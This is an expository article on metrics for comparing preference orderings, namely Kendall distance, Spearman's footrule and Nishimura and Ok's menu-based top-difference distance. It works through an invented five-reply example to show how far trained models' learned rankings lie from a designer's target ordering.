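# Measuring how far a model's learned preference ordering lies from a target value ordering

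## Orderings, menus and choices

A preference ordering ranks a set of options from better to worse. The distance between two orderings is a number that is zero when they agree and larger the more they differ. Economists and social choice theorists developed these distances to compare voters, committees and the subjects of choice experiments. The distances can also measure how far a trained AI model's ranking of answers is from the ranking its designers want.

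The standard measure, which goes back to John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell, counts the pairs of options that the two orderings rank in opposite ways. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, proposed an alternative for settings where a ranking matters mainly because someone will use it to choose. Their measure compares the choices a person would make under each ordering, across every set of options they might face.

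### The target and the learned ordering

The target ordering is the ranking that a system's designers or users specify as correct. Some designers write it as a list of values with priorities. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses a 26-clause constitution that covers ten values and states which takes priority when two conflict. Others define it by grading sample answers. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, contains example conversations in which OpenAI (2025) labels each reply as compliant, as having minor issues or as a violation. In one example, the assistant has a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions include that word. OpenAI labels a refusal compliant and the false answer "No" a violation, commenting that the assistant should refuse rather than lie. The target can also come from the user. In *Implementing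 Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) use a user's own preferences as the standard for a language model in a car's interface.

The learned ordering is the ranking of the same options that a trained model's scores, comparisons or choices imply. It is easiest to see in a reward model, a model that learns from human comparisons to give each answer a score, which developers then use to train or steer another model. Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry model, as Chawla, Thompson and Young note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). Each answer *i* has a score θᵢ, and the probability that *i* wins against *j* is

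P(*i* beats *j*) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

The higher score wins more than half the time, so sorting the answers by score gives the learned ordering.

To rank a language model's preferences from its written answers, researchers usually ask it which of two options is better, repeat the question for many pairs and assemble a ranking from the replies. Chawla and colleagues did this with seven open-weight models and four sets of 50 items, including jokes and American cities, asking each model about every pair within each set. The ranking depends on the question, so a learned ordering always describes a model under a particular way of asking. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) derives two rankings of the same 16 values for each of 24 models, one from abstract comparisons of values and one from the model's choices in moral dilemmas, and the two need not match. Chawla and colleagues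 use "preference" to mean that a model behaves as if it chose by an ordering, which implies nothing about its inner workings.

### Five replies

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A user asks an assistant a factual question, and the assistant could send any of five replies:

- *a*, a correct answer with its uncertainty stated
- *b*, a correct answer
- *c*, a partial answer
- *d*, a refusal
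- *e*, a confident false answer

The target is *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* > *e*, where > means "better than". The example is invented, but parts of it have counterparts in real specifications. OpenAI's verdict on the "delve" question ranks *d* above *e*. Its guidance on a user who gets dizzy when standing up comes close to ranking *a* above *b*. Under that guidance, an answer that names the likely cause among several possible ones is compliant, while the flat diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension" is a violation.

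### Strict rankings, ties and gaps

Logicians usually start from one relation, "at least as good as", and define the rest from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. Option *x* is better than *y* if *x* is at least as good as *y* but *y* is not at least as good as *x*. If each is at least as good as the other, the relation is indifference, written *x* ~ *y*. For example, a designer who would toss a coin between *a* and *b* is indifferent between them. If neither is at least as good as the other, the two are incomparable, as *c* and *d* are for a designer who has no view on whether half an answer is better than none.

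Orderings differ in whether they are complete and whether they are transitive. An ordering is complete if, for every pair of items, it ranks one above the other or ranks them as equal. It is transitive if *x* is at least as good as *z* whenever *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* is at least as good as *z*.

A strict ranking (in mathematics, a linear order) is complete and transitive and has no ties, as in the target *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* > *e*. A weak order is complete and transitive but may contain ties, as in *a* ~ *b* > *c* > *d* > *e*. A partial order, as usually defined, is transitive and has no ties between different options, but may leave pairs unranked. For example, it may rank *a* above *b*, *b* above both *c* and *d*, and both of those above *e*, without ranking *c* against *d*. A preorder is transitive and may contain both ties and unranked pairs.

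A gap differs from a tie in that it remains when one option is slightly improved, although in both cases neither option is better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) discusses at length the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but to most people it doesn't seem to be. Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. John Broome thinks the comparison is vague, while Ruth Chang argues for a further relation, "on a par", beyond better, worse and equal. On either view, it would be a mistake to record the pair as a tie.

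Gaps are common in real targets. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) states that its objectives "only provide a partial order on preferences" and settle only some clear-cut cases. Labelled answers leave gaps too. In one of OpenAI's later examples, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The compliant reply explains that it can't use miles and gives kilometres. OpenAI labels two other replies as violations, a flat refusal because it is unhelpful and a silent switch to kilometres because it misleads. Both rank below the compliant reply, but the labels don't show whether the two are equally bad or were never compared.

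The reason for a gap can matter when someone has to fill it. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, distinguish three cases: a person cannot decide between two options, an observer has seen only part of a person's complete ranking, or the members of a committee or family disagree. A company's specification could have gaps for all three reasons. How ties and gaps affect a measured distance is a separate problem, which the five-reply example avoids by using strict rankings throughout.

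### Menus and choice sets

A menu is a set of at least two options from which one must be chosen, such as {*b*, *d*, *e*}. An assistant can rarely choose from every conceivable reply. If it drafts three replies and sends one, those three are the menu. Five options give 26 possible menus: ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and the full set.

The choice set of a menu consists of the options that no other option in the menu beats. Under the target, the choice set of {*b*, *d*, *e*} is {*b*}. A strict ranking always leaves exactly one option, but ties or gaps can leave several. For example, if *a* ~ *b*, the choice set of {*a*, *b*, *c*} is {*a*, *b*}.

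Under this rule, an option can be chosen if no other option on the menu is strictly better. A stricter rule requires the option to be at least as good as every other option on the menu. The two rules agree whenever the ordering is complete. But if *c* and *d* are incomparable, the stricter rule selects nothing from {*c*, *d*}, while the first rule selects both, so researchers who study incomplete preferences generally prefer the first rule.

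An example from Karnysheva and colleagues shows why it helps to look at menus one at a time. A user wants protection from rain and ranks an umbrella and a raincoat equal first, then a jacket, then a laptop and keys, equal last. One software agent sorts the objects into useful (umbrella, raincoat) and not useful (the rest). Another puts them in a strict order: raincoat, umbrella, jacket, laptop, keys. Offered an umbrella and a jacket, both agents pick the umbrella, as the user would, so either could pass a test that used only menus like this one. Offered a jacket and keys, the first agent has no basis for choosing, although the user prefers the jacket. Offered an umbrella and a raincoat, the second agent always picks the raincoat, although the user ranks them equally.

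Choice sets also show why transitivity matters. Suppose a model's answers put *b* above *c*, *c* above *d* and *d* above *b*. Then each option in {*b*, *c*, *d*} is beaten by another, and the choice set is empty. Every finite menu has an unbeaten option exactly when the ordering contains no such cycle, a known result that Nishimura and Ok restate. Language models do produce cycles. For nearly every combination of model and dataset, Chawla and colleagues found more of this inconsistency than random noise around a single ranking could explain. A single learned ordering is therefore a simplification for some models.

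### Five models

Suppose now that five models, trained for the same task, have ended up with the following learned orderings of the five replies.

| Ordering | From best to worst | Change from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target | *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* > *e* | none |
| M1 | *b* > *a* > *c* > *d* > *e* | *a* and *b* trade places |
| M2 | *a* > *b* > *c* > *e* > *d* | *d* and *e* trade places |
| M3 | *a* > *b* > *e* > *d* > *c* | the last three run backwards |
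| M4 | *e* > *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* | *e* moves from last to first |
| M5 | *b* > *c* > *d* > *e* > *a* | *a* moves from first to last |

Which of them is furthest from the target?

By the number of reversed pairs, M1 and M2 are equally close to the target, since each reverses one pair. M3 is further away because it reverses all three comparisons among *c*, *d* and *e*. M4 and M5 tie for furthest, since each puts one reply on the wrong side of all the others.

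The comparison changes when we measure choices. M2 departs from the target only when the only available replies are a refusal and a falsehood. M1 departs from it whenever *a* and *b* are both on the menu, so it is now much worse than M2. It is also worse than M3 if every menu counts equally. Despite its reversed pairs, M3 makes the right choice whenever *a* or *b* is available, and more menus contain both of those replies than contain neither. M4 and M5 still tie, because M4 goes wrong on every menu that includes *e* and M5 on every menu that includes *a*.

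That tie looks odd given what the user receives. M4 sends the confident false answer whenever it is available, whereas M5 sends it only on the menu {*a*, *e*}. With all five replies available, M5 sends a correct answer that omits its uncertainty. If falsehoods do enough damage, M2 is also worse than M1, despite making fewer mistakes. M1's many mistakes are small, each a correct answer in place of a slightly better one, while M2's only mistake is to send a falsehood when it could have refused.

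The orderings cannot settle how much damage is enough, because an ordering records only which of two options is better, not by how much. Scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the five replies represent the target, and so do scores of 100, 99, 60, 50 and 0. On the first scale, sending *b* instead of *a* loses as much as sending *e* instead of *d*. On the second, the first mistake loses one point and the other loses fifty. Anyone who wants to measure losses therefore needs a scale of value in addition to the ranking, and has to defend that scale separately.

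### What a distance takes for granted

A metric is a distance that meets three conditions. It is zero when the two things compared are the same and positive otherwise. It is symmetric, meaning that the distance is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Straight-line distance between towns is a metric. A semimetric, as Nishimura and Ok use the term, meets the same conditions except that it may also be zero for two different things. A measure that checked only which reply comes first overall would be a semimetric, because it would give a distance of zero between the target and M2 even though they differ.

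Measures built on choice sets can also fail to distinguish indifference from incomparability. If a designer is indifferent among all five replies, or finds all five incomparable, every reply on every menu is unbeaten, so comparing choice sets cannot separate the two cases. Nishimura and Ok show that the problem disappears when all the orderings under comparison are weak orders, or when all are partial orders. Strict rankings belong to both groups.

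A metric is symmetric, so it gives the same distance whichever of the two orderings is the specification and whichever is the trained model's. For alignment, this means that the distance cannot show which ordering is the target or whether that target is right. *Constitutional Value Potentials* demonstrates this in part of its experiment by reversing the priority clause in the model's instructions while leaving the user's request unchanged. A response that had followed the original clause would violate the reversed one.

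Targets change in ordinary use too. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as "a living document", so an unchanged model can move closer to the target or further from it when OpenAI revises the text. People also dispute what a specification requires. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI wants models to follow a chain of command, made up of the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people would disagree with the result. The five-reply target can be disputed in the same way. A poisons helpline might reasonably rank a refusal above a partial answer, because a caller could act on incomplete advice. A model at distance zero from *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* > *e* would then be wrong for that helpline whenever those two replies were the best available.

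## Counting the pairs ranked in opposite order

A pair of options is discordant if one ordering ranks *x* above *y* and the other ranks *y* above *x*. The Kendall distance between two strict rankings is the number of discordant pairs, which can be found by checking each pair of options. It is named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, who wrote about it in 1938, but *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* (Can and Storcken, 2013) traces its use back to Cramer in 1750. The paper also lists other names for it, including swap distance, inversion metric and bubble-sort distance.

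A set of *n* options contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the five replies form ten pairs. The five models compare with the target as follows.

| Model | From best to worst | Discordant pairs | Kendall distance (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | *b* > *a* > *c* > *d* > *e* | *ab* | 1 |
| M2 | *a* > *b* > *c* > *e* > *d* | *de* | 1 |
| M3 | *a* > *b* > *e* > *d* > *c* | *cd*, *ce*, *de* | 3 |
| M4 | *e* > *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* | *ae*, *be*, *ce*, *de* | 4 |
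| M5 | *b* > *c* > *d* > *e* > *a* | *ab*, *ac*, *ad*, *ae* | 4 |

Diaconis (1988), in *Metrics on Groups, and Their Statistical Uses*, describes a quick way to count by hand for longer lists. We number the options by their place in the target, write the numbers in the learned order, and count the pairs in which a larger number comes before a smaller one. M5 becomes 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. Each of the first four numbers comes before the 1, and no other pair is out of order, so the distance is 4.

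### Swapping neighbours

The Kendall distance is also the smallest number of swaps between adjacent options needed to turn the learned ordering into the target. Some authors define the distance this way, and others define it as the number of discordant pairs. *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (Aveni, Crippa and Principi, 2024) uses both definitions.

The two definitions agree because swapping two neighbours reverses the order of those two options and no other pair. Every other option stays above both or below both. Each swap therefore changes the number of discordant pairs by exactly one, a fact that Hadjicostas and Monico (2015) use as a step in a longer proof in *A new inequality related to the Diaconis-Graham inequalities and a new characterisation*. An ordering with three discordant pairs thus needs at least three swaps to reach the target.

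Three swaps are also enough. If every option were correctly placed above the one just below it, transitivity would put the whole list in the target's order. So as long as the ordering differs from the target, some pair of neighbours is in the wrong order, and swapping them reduces the count by one.

M3, for example, starts as *a*, *b*, *e*, *d*, *c*. Swapping *e* and *d* gives *a*, *b*, *d*, *e*, *c*. Swapping *e* and *c* then gives *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*, *e*, and swapping *d* and *c* gives the target order. M4 takes four swaps because *e* has to move down past each of the other four replies.

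### The chance of misordering a random pair

The count of reversed pairs is hard to interpret without the number of options, since four is a lot among five options but very few among fifty. Dividing the count by the total number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, gives the normalised Kendall distance, which runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for a complete reversal and is 0.3 for M3.

For strict rankings, the normalised distance is the number of discordant pairs divided by the total number of pairs, which is also the probability that the two rankings order a randomly drawn pair differently. *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) uses this probability to measure how similar two users' preferences are, so that a recommender system can predict a new user's tastes from those of the most similar existing users. In our example, a pair drawn at random from the five replies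 has a 30 per cent chance of being one that M3 ranks wrongly.

A random ranking gets each pair right half the time, so a model that had learned nothing about the target would score 0.5 on average, not 1. Diaconis gives the variance of the unnormalised distance as *n*(*n* − 1)(2*n* + 5)/72. With five options, a random ranking has an average distance of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so M4 and M5 could easily have reached their distance of 4 by chance. Of the 120 possible orderings of five replies, 49 are at least as close to the target as M4 and M5, and only five are at least as close as M1 and M2. With fifty options, the normalised distance of a random ranking still averages 0.5, but its standard deviation is about 0.05, so a score of 0.4 would be much less likely to occur by chance.

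Kendall's rank correlation (τ) expresses the same information on a different scale. It equals one minus twice the normalised distance, so identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1 and random rankings average 0. M1 has a τ of 0.8 and M4 has a τ of 0.2.

### Pairwise accuracy

Developers often test a reward model on pairs of answers whose correct order they know. The model's pairwise accuracy is the share of those pairs that it ranks as the target does. Under two conditions, this accuracy equals one minus the normalised Kendall distance.

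The first condition concerns the mix of pairs. Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be the share of the test set that consists of comparisons between *x* and *y*. Then

accuracy = 1 − (the sum of *p*(*x*, *y*) over all discordant pairs).

If every pair makes up the same share of the test, the sum is the normalised Kendall distance. M1's accuracy is then 90 per cent and M3's is 70 per cent.

Real comparison data may not include every pair equally often. Suppose the developers collect their test pairs from an assistant that usually answers correctly, so most comparisons are between two correct answers. Of 100 comparisons, 55 set *a* against *b*, and each of the other nine pairs appears five times. M1 gets all 55 comparisons of *a* and *b* wrong, so its accuracy is 45 per cent. M3 gets 15 comparisons wrong, so its accuracy is 85 per cent. M1 scores far lower than M3 on this test, even though it is closer to the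 target by Kendall distance.

A test made up of obvious contrasts would also distort the result. If every comparison set the best reply against the confident falsehood, M1, M2 and M3 would all score 100 per cent, while M4 and M5 would score zero. Accuracy therefore measures the distance between orderings only to the extent that evaluators control how often each pair appears, or correct for it.

The other condition is that neither ordering contains ties. If the target ranks *a* and *b* equally but the model always ranks one item above the other, neither order matches the target, and the testers must either drop the pair or make up a rule for scoring it.

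### Betweenness and the other axioms

In 1959 Kemeny arrived at the same measure without starting from pairs. He listed conditions that any reasonable distance between rankings should meet and claimed that only one distance meets them. He and Snell published the proof in 1962. Their rankings could contain ties, but the argument is easier to follow for rankings without ties.

Can and Storcken set out the five conditions, including these four. The distance must be a metric. It must be neutral, meaning that relabeling the options in the same way in both rankings leaves it unchanged. Its smallest positive value must be 1, which only fixes the unit. It must also be reducible, meaning that if two rankings agree on a block of options at the top or bottom, deleting that block leaves the distance unchanged.

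The remaining condition, betweenness, constrains the distance most. One ranking lies between two others if, on every pair of options, it agrees with at least one of them. The distance between the outer two must then equal the sum of their distances from the middle one, as with three towns along a straight road. M2 lies between the target and M3, since it agrees with M3 about *d* and *e* and with the target about every other pair. The target is 1 away from M2 and M2 is 2 away from M3, so the target is 3 away from M3. M1 does not lie between them, because it reverses *a* and *b*, on which the target and M3 agree. Going from the target to M3 through M1 gives a total distance of 1 + 4 = 5.

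Betweenness rules out some valid metrics. Can and Storcken mention one that assigns a distance of 1 to any two different rankings, however slight the difference. It fails betweenness because it puts M3 at distance 1 from the target, although the distances from the target to M2 and from M2 to M3 add up to 2.

Their proof for strict rankings is short, and it explains a good deal about the measure. Take three options in adjacent places, in the order *x*, *y*, *z*, and reverse them by swapping neighbours. There are two ways to do it in three swaps:

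- *xyz* → *yxz* → *yzx* → *zyx*, which swaps the upper two places, then the lower two, then the upper two again
- *xyz* → *xzy* → *zxy* → *zyx*, which swaps the lower two, then the upper two, then the lower two again

By neutrality, the distance a swap adds can depend on where it happens but not on which options are involved. Let *p* be the distance for a swap in the upper two places and *q* the distance for one in the lower two. Every ranking along either route lies between the start and the end, so by betweenness the swap distances on each route must add up to the same total. That gives 2*p* + *q* = *p* + 2*q*, which means *p* = *q*. The same reasoning applies to any three adjacent places, so a swap adds the same distance anywhere in the list. Since the shortest route between any two rankings consists of swaps that each correct one discordant pair, the distance must be the number of discordant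 pairs multiplied by some constant.

M1 and M2 are therefore equally far from the target under any neutral metric that satisfies betweenness. This follows immediately from reducibility, because deleting the replies on which each model agrees with the target leaves one reversed pair in both cases. Dropping reducibility as a condition would not allow the two distances to differ, because Can and Storcken show that the other four conditions imply it.

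A designer mainly worried about false answers might prefer to give up neutrality. Can and Storcken describe a variant that counts twice every pair that contains a chosen option. If that option is *e*, M2's distance doubles to 2 while M1's stays at 1, and M4, at 8, is now further from the target than M5, at 5. The variant still satisfies betweenness, but the extra weight on *e* is a judgement about falsehoods that the designer has to supply from outside the two rankings.

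Kemeny and Snell's convention doubles the count, which matters when comparing published figures. They represent a ranking as the set of statements of the form "*x* is at least as good as *y*" that hold in it, and count the statements that hold in only one of the two rankings. M1's reversal of *a* and *b* removes "*a* is at least as good as *b*" and adds "*b* is at least as good as *a*", which makes two differences. The doubling is sensible when ties are possible, because moving from *a* > *b* to a tie adds one statement and removes none, so it counts as one step and a full reversal counts as two. By this convention the five models score 2, 2, 6, 8 and 8. The normalised distance stays the same if the maximum is also doubled.

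### Spearman's footrule

Spearman's footrule, another common measure, adds up the number of places each option has moved, in either direction, between the target ordering and the learned one. In M1, *a* and *b* have each moved one place, so the footrule is 2. In M3, *c* and *e* have each moved two places and *d* has not moved, so the footrule is 4. In M4, *e* has moved four places and the other replies one each, so the footrule is 8.

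The mathematicians Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the two measures can never drift far apart. If *K* is the Kendall distance and *F* the footrule, then

*K* ≤ *F* ≤ 2*K*.

The values above satisfy this, with a footrule of 2 and a *K* of 1 for M1, 4 and 3 for M3, and 8 and 4 for M4. The footrule is at most 2*K* because *K* swaps of neighbours are enough to turn one ranking into the other, and each swap moves two options by one place each, which changes the footrule by at most 2.

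The lower limit is harder to prove, and Diaconis and Graham proved a stronger result, which Hadjicostas and Monico state as *K* + *X* ≤ *F*. Here *X* is the smallest number of swaps needed to restore the target when any two options can be swapped, not just neighbours. A single swap, between *c* and *e*, restores the target from M3's ordering, so M3's footrule must be at least 3 + 1 = 4, and its actual value is 4.

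M1 and M4 reach the upper limit, and M3 falls short of it. *A re‐examination of the Diaconis‐Graham inequality on the symmetric group*, a talk abstract by Hadjicostas and Monico, states that the footrule equals twice the Kendall distance exactly when no three options appear in completely reversed order. M3 reverses *c*, *d* and *e*. The middle option, *d*, has changed places with both of the others and ended up where it began, so it adds nothing to the footrule even though it belongs to two reversed pairs.

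For this reason the two measures can disagree about which of two rankings is closer. Ha and Haddawy give an example with three ways to spend an evening, labeled here *a*, *b* and *c*. The target is *a* > *b* > *c*, and the two rankings are *b* > *c* > *a* and *c* > *b* > *a*. Both have a footrule of 4, but their Kendall distances are 2 and 3, because the first ranking still has *b* and *c* in the right order and the second has no pair in the right order.

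Ha and Haddawy object to the footrule for a more basic reason. It subtracts one place number from another, which treats the step from first to second as equal to the step from fourth to fifth, although an ordering doesn't show how large its steps are. Counting pairs avoids this problem because it doesn't use place numbers.

The footrule is useful mainly because it makes some calculations easier. A company may want to derive its target from several people's rankings. One method, which goes back to Kemeny, is to find the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance from all of theirs. Aveni and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard even with four rankings, so no known method solves it in reasonable time once the list is long. The ranking with the smallest total footrule distance can be found efficiently, and by the inequality, its total Kendall distance is at most twice the smallest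 possible.

### What pair counting has going for it, and the main objection

In *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010) say that Kendall's measure remains popular, even among people who know its faults, partly because it is simple. A count of reversed pairs is easy to check and doesn't require choosing any weights.

The count also suits the data that developers have. Since the normalised distance is the chance of misordering a random pair, a random sample of pairs is enough to estimate it. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, but a random sample of 400 gives an estimate with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The count is still defined when a model's answers do not form a ranking. If a model prefers *b* to *c*, *c* to *d* and *d* to *b*, it disagrees with the target on one of the three pairs. That number can't be interpreted as a count of neighbour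 swaps, though, because there is no ranking to reorder.

Pair counting also doesn't require a forecast of which options will be available when the model has to choose, so it is convenient for developers who cannot predict how people will use a system. But without information about use, the measure has to treat every pair alike, which leads to the main objection.

Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, illustrate the problem with a list of the world's ten best cities to live in, headed by Melbourne and Vienna. Swapping those two changes the winner, while most readers would have to search to notice a swap between Toronto and Calgary, in fourth and fifth place. The Kendall distance is 1 in both cases. The paper also cites web search data showing that the first result attracts far more clicks than the second, while the differences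 further down the page are much smaller.

M1 and M2 are the same case with replies in place of cities. M1 errs at the top of the list and M2 at the bottom, but both score 1. Several authors have proposed versions that give more weight to a swap near the top. By Can and Storcken's theorem, any such version violates one of the conditions that single out the Kendall distance. For example, Rast's *Perspectival Disagreement* drops symmetry, so the distance from John's preferences to Mary's can differ from the distance from Mary's to John's.

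The top of the list may not always deserve more weight. Farnoud and colleagues themselves remark that readers of a list of a hundred cities might care about the ten worst as well as the ten best. A second common criticism of Kendall's measure is that it ignores how similar the swapped items are. Kumar and Vassilvitskii argue that swapping two near-duplicates should add little to the distance, even at the top of a list. M1 swaps two correct answers, whereas M2 swaps a refusal and a falsehood, so M1's mistake is worse if position matters most, but M2's is worse if the difference between the swapped options matters most.

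The case for weighting the top assumes that the top options are usually available. Rast imagines a restaurant that has run out of everything except pizza and steak, the two dishes John likes least. The order of the dishes at the bottom of John's list now decides what he eats. Similarly, an assistant's ranking of *d* and *e* doesn't affect what it does if its drafts always include a correct answer, but it matters a great deal if the assistant often has only a refusal and a falsehood to choose from.

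## Comparing what two orderings choose from every menu

A ranking of replies affects a user only through the reply the assistant picks from those available. So another way to compare two rankings is to count the menus, or sets of available replies, on which they lead to different picks.

Nishimura and Ok use four tickets from the 2020 US presidential election to show how this comparison differs from counting pairs. Suppose Ann and Bob both rank the Trump and Biden tickets above two minor-party tickets and disagree only about which major ticket is better. Carl and Dana both support Trump and disagree only about the order of the minor-party tickets. Ann and Bob cast opposing votes, while Carl and Dana vote the same way. Yet the Kendall distance between the two rankings is 1 in both cases.

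### Adding up the differences

The basic formula comes from Klamler (2008), in *A distance measure for choice functions*. A choice function is a rule that gives, for each menu, the options that a person or system would choose from it. The distance between two choice functions *C* and *C*′ is

Σ |*C*(*S*) Δ *C*′(*S*)|, summed over all menus *S*.

Δ denotes the set of options in only one of the two choice sets, and the vertical bars denote the size of that set. If one system would choose *b* from {*b*, *d*, *e*} and another would choose *d*, that set is {*b*, *d*}, so the menu adds 2 to the distance.

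Klamler's distance compares choices directly, so it also applies to a system whose choices fit no ordering. Suppose a model picks exactly as the target does, except that it picks *b* from {*a*, *b*, *c*}. It still picks *a* from {*a*, *b*}, so no ordering could produce its choices. Its distance from the target is 2.

Nishimura and Ok apply the same sum to choices that come from orderings. They proposed the measure in a 2022 preprint, and the journal *Mathematics of Operations Research* published the paper in 2024. If *M*(*S*, *R*) is the choice set of ordering *R* on menu *S*, the top-difference distance between *R* and *R*′ is

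*D*(*R*, *R*′) = Σ |*M*(*S*, *R*) Δ *M*(*S*, *R*′)|, summed over all menus *S*.

A strict ranking chooses exactly one option from each menu. Two strict rankings therefore add 0 to *D* for each menu where they choose the same option and 2 for each menu where they choose different ones, so *D* is twice the number of menus where their choices differ.

With five replies and 26 menus, we can find the distances by hand:

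- M1 reverses *a* and *b*, so it differs from the target on every menu that contains both. Each of the other three replies may be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 menus.
- M2 reverses *d* and *e*. The only menu it gets wrong is {*d*, *e*}, since any larger menu containing both also contains a better reply that M2 and the target both prefer.
- M3 has *a* and *b* in the right places, so it can go wrong only on menus made up of *c*, *d* and *e*. There are four of these, and it picks wrongly from all of them.
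- M4 sends *e* whenever it can, and the target never does. Fifteen menus combine *e* with at least one other reply.
- M5 never sends *a* if there is an alternative, and the target always sends *a* if it can. Fifteen menus contain *a*.

| Model | Discordant pairs (out of 10) | Menus with a different pick (out of 26) | Top-difference distance *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| M2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
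| M3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| M4 | 4 | 15 | 30 |
| M5 | 4 | 15 | 30 |

M1 and M2 are essentially the example Nishimura and Ok use to introduce their measure. Their example reverses the top two of five options in one ordering and the bottom two in another, and gives the same distances of 16 and 2.

The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. M3 is three times as far from the target as M1 by pairs, but only half as far by choices. M1 is still the better model if an assistant's drafts only ever include *c*, *d* and *e*, because M1 never chooses wrongly among them and M3 always does.

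### Why errors near the top count for more

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the pick on menus that contain both of them and nothing ranked above them. Each option below them may be present or absent, so with *m* options below, the swap changes the pick on 2^*m* menus. In a list of five, swapping the top two changes the pick on eight menus. Swapping second and third changes it on four, swapping third and fourth on two, and swapping the last two on one.

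By contrast, every neighbour swap adds the same amount to the Kendall distance. As Can and Storcken's proof showed, that follows from betweenness, the condition that distances add up whenever one ranking lies between two others. The top-difference distance cannot meet that condition in full, and M3 shows why. There are two ways to reverse *c*, *d* and *e* in three swaps:

- *cde* → *ced* → *ecd* → *edc* changes one menu, then two, then one, for a total of 4
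- *cde* → *dce* → *dec* → *edc* changes two menus, then one, then two, for a total of 5

M3 differs from the target on only four menus, but the total is 5 because {*c*, *d*, *e*} is counted twice. Along that route, the pick from this menu changes from *c* to *d* and later from *d* to *e*.

Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, use a three-option example of the same kind. They prove that double counting can always be avoided by passing through the list repeatedly from bottom to top and swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order. The choice from each menu then changes at most once, so the number of menus whose choice changes along the way equals the number on which the two rankings differ.

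### The four axioms

Kemeny and Snell supported the pair count by showing that it is the only distance that meets certain conditions. Nishimura and Ok did the same for *D* with four axioms. Their result covers every ordering without cycles, including orderings that have ties or leave some pairs unranked.

To allow for gaps, they use steps smaller than a swap. Each step either removes a strict preference, so that neither option beats the other, or adds one where there was none. Changing the target into M1 takes two steps, first removing *a* > *b* and then adding *b* > *a*.

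When a step brings an ordering closer to a destination ordering, the additivity axiom requires the distance from start to destination to equal the length of the step plus the distance that remains. Such a step can add a preference that the destination has or remove one that the destination lacks. Removing *x* > *y* qualifies only if every option that the destination ranks above *y* is already ranked above *y* in the starting ordering.

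This extra condition prevents the double counting described above. To get from the target to M3, we cannot begin by removing *c* > *d*, because M3 ranks *e* above *d* and the target does not. We have to change the ranking of *d* and *e* first, and that route gives the correct total of 4. Nishimura and Ok prove that a permitted route exists between any two orderings with the same ties.

The doubling rule sets the size of each step. Adding or removing *x* > *y* can affect only whether *y* belongs to the choice set, and only on menus that contain *x* and *y* but no other option that beats *y*. If *k* other options do not beat *y*, each may be present or absent, so the step affects 2^*k* menus. The rule therefore makes the step 2^*k* times as long as it would be if every other option beat both *x* and *y* and the step affected only the menu {*x*, *y*}.

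In the change from the target to M1, removing *a* > *b* adds *b* to the choice set on the eight menus that contain both, since *c*, *d* and *e* do not beat *b*. Adding *b* > *a* then removes *a* from the choice set on the same eight menus. Each step has length 8, so the total is 16. For M2, each step changes the choice set only on {*d*, *e*}, so the total is 2.

The neutrality axiom gives the basic step a length of 1 whichever two options are involved. This sets the unit of measurement and prevents the distance from weighting some options more heavily than others.

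The last axiom makes the distance depend only on strict preferences. If two orderings have the same strict preferences, the distance between them must be zero, even if two options are tied in one and not compared in the other. The axiom has no effect on strict rankings.

*D* is the only semimetric that satisfies all four axioms. Dropping neutrality allows a wider class, in which each option has its own weight. For each menu, the distance then increases by the total weight of the options that belong to exactly one of the two choice sets.

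The weights belong to single options, even though every step involves two, because of an equation much like the one in Can and Storcken's proof. Take three options *x*, *y* and *z* that all the others beat, with no ranking among the three, and suppose we want to place both *x* and *z* above *y*. Let *p* be the basic length of adding *x* > *y* and *q* the basic length of adding *z* > *y*. If we add *x* > *y* first, that step affects two menus, {*x*, *y*} and {*x*, *y*, *z*}, and adding *z* > *y* then affects only {*y*, *z*}. The total is 2*p* + *q*. In the opposite order it is *p* + 2*q*. The totals must be equal, so *p* = *q*. The basic length of a step therefore depends on which option drops out of the choice set, not on which option beats it.

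### Giving some options more weight

Item weights can break the tie between M4 and M5. Suppose *e* has a weight of 2 and every other reply has a weight of 1. M4 wrongly sends *e* on 15 menus, so its distance rises from 30 to 45. M5 wrongly sends *e* on only one menu, so its distance rises to 31.

Putting M2 further away than M1 takes a much larger weight on *e*. M2's distance is the weight of *d* plus the weight of *e*, while M1's is eight times the combined weight of *a* and *b*. If the other replies keep a weight of 1, *e* would need a weight above 15. Again, this weight has to come from outside the rankings. In Nishimura and Ok's election example, an analyst might give the two major tickets more weight for reasons unrelated to any voter's preferences.

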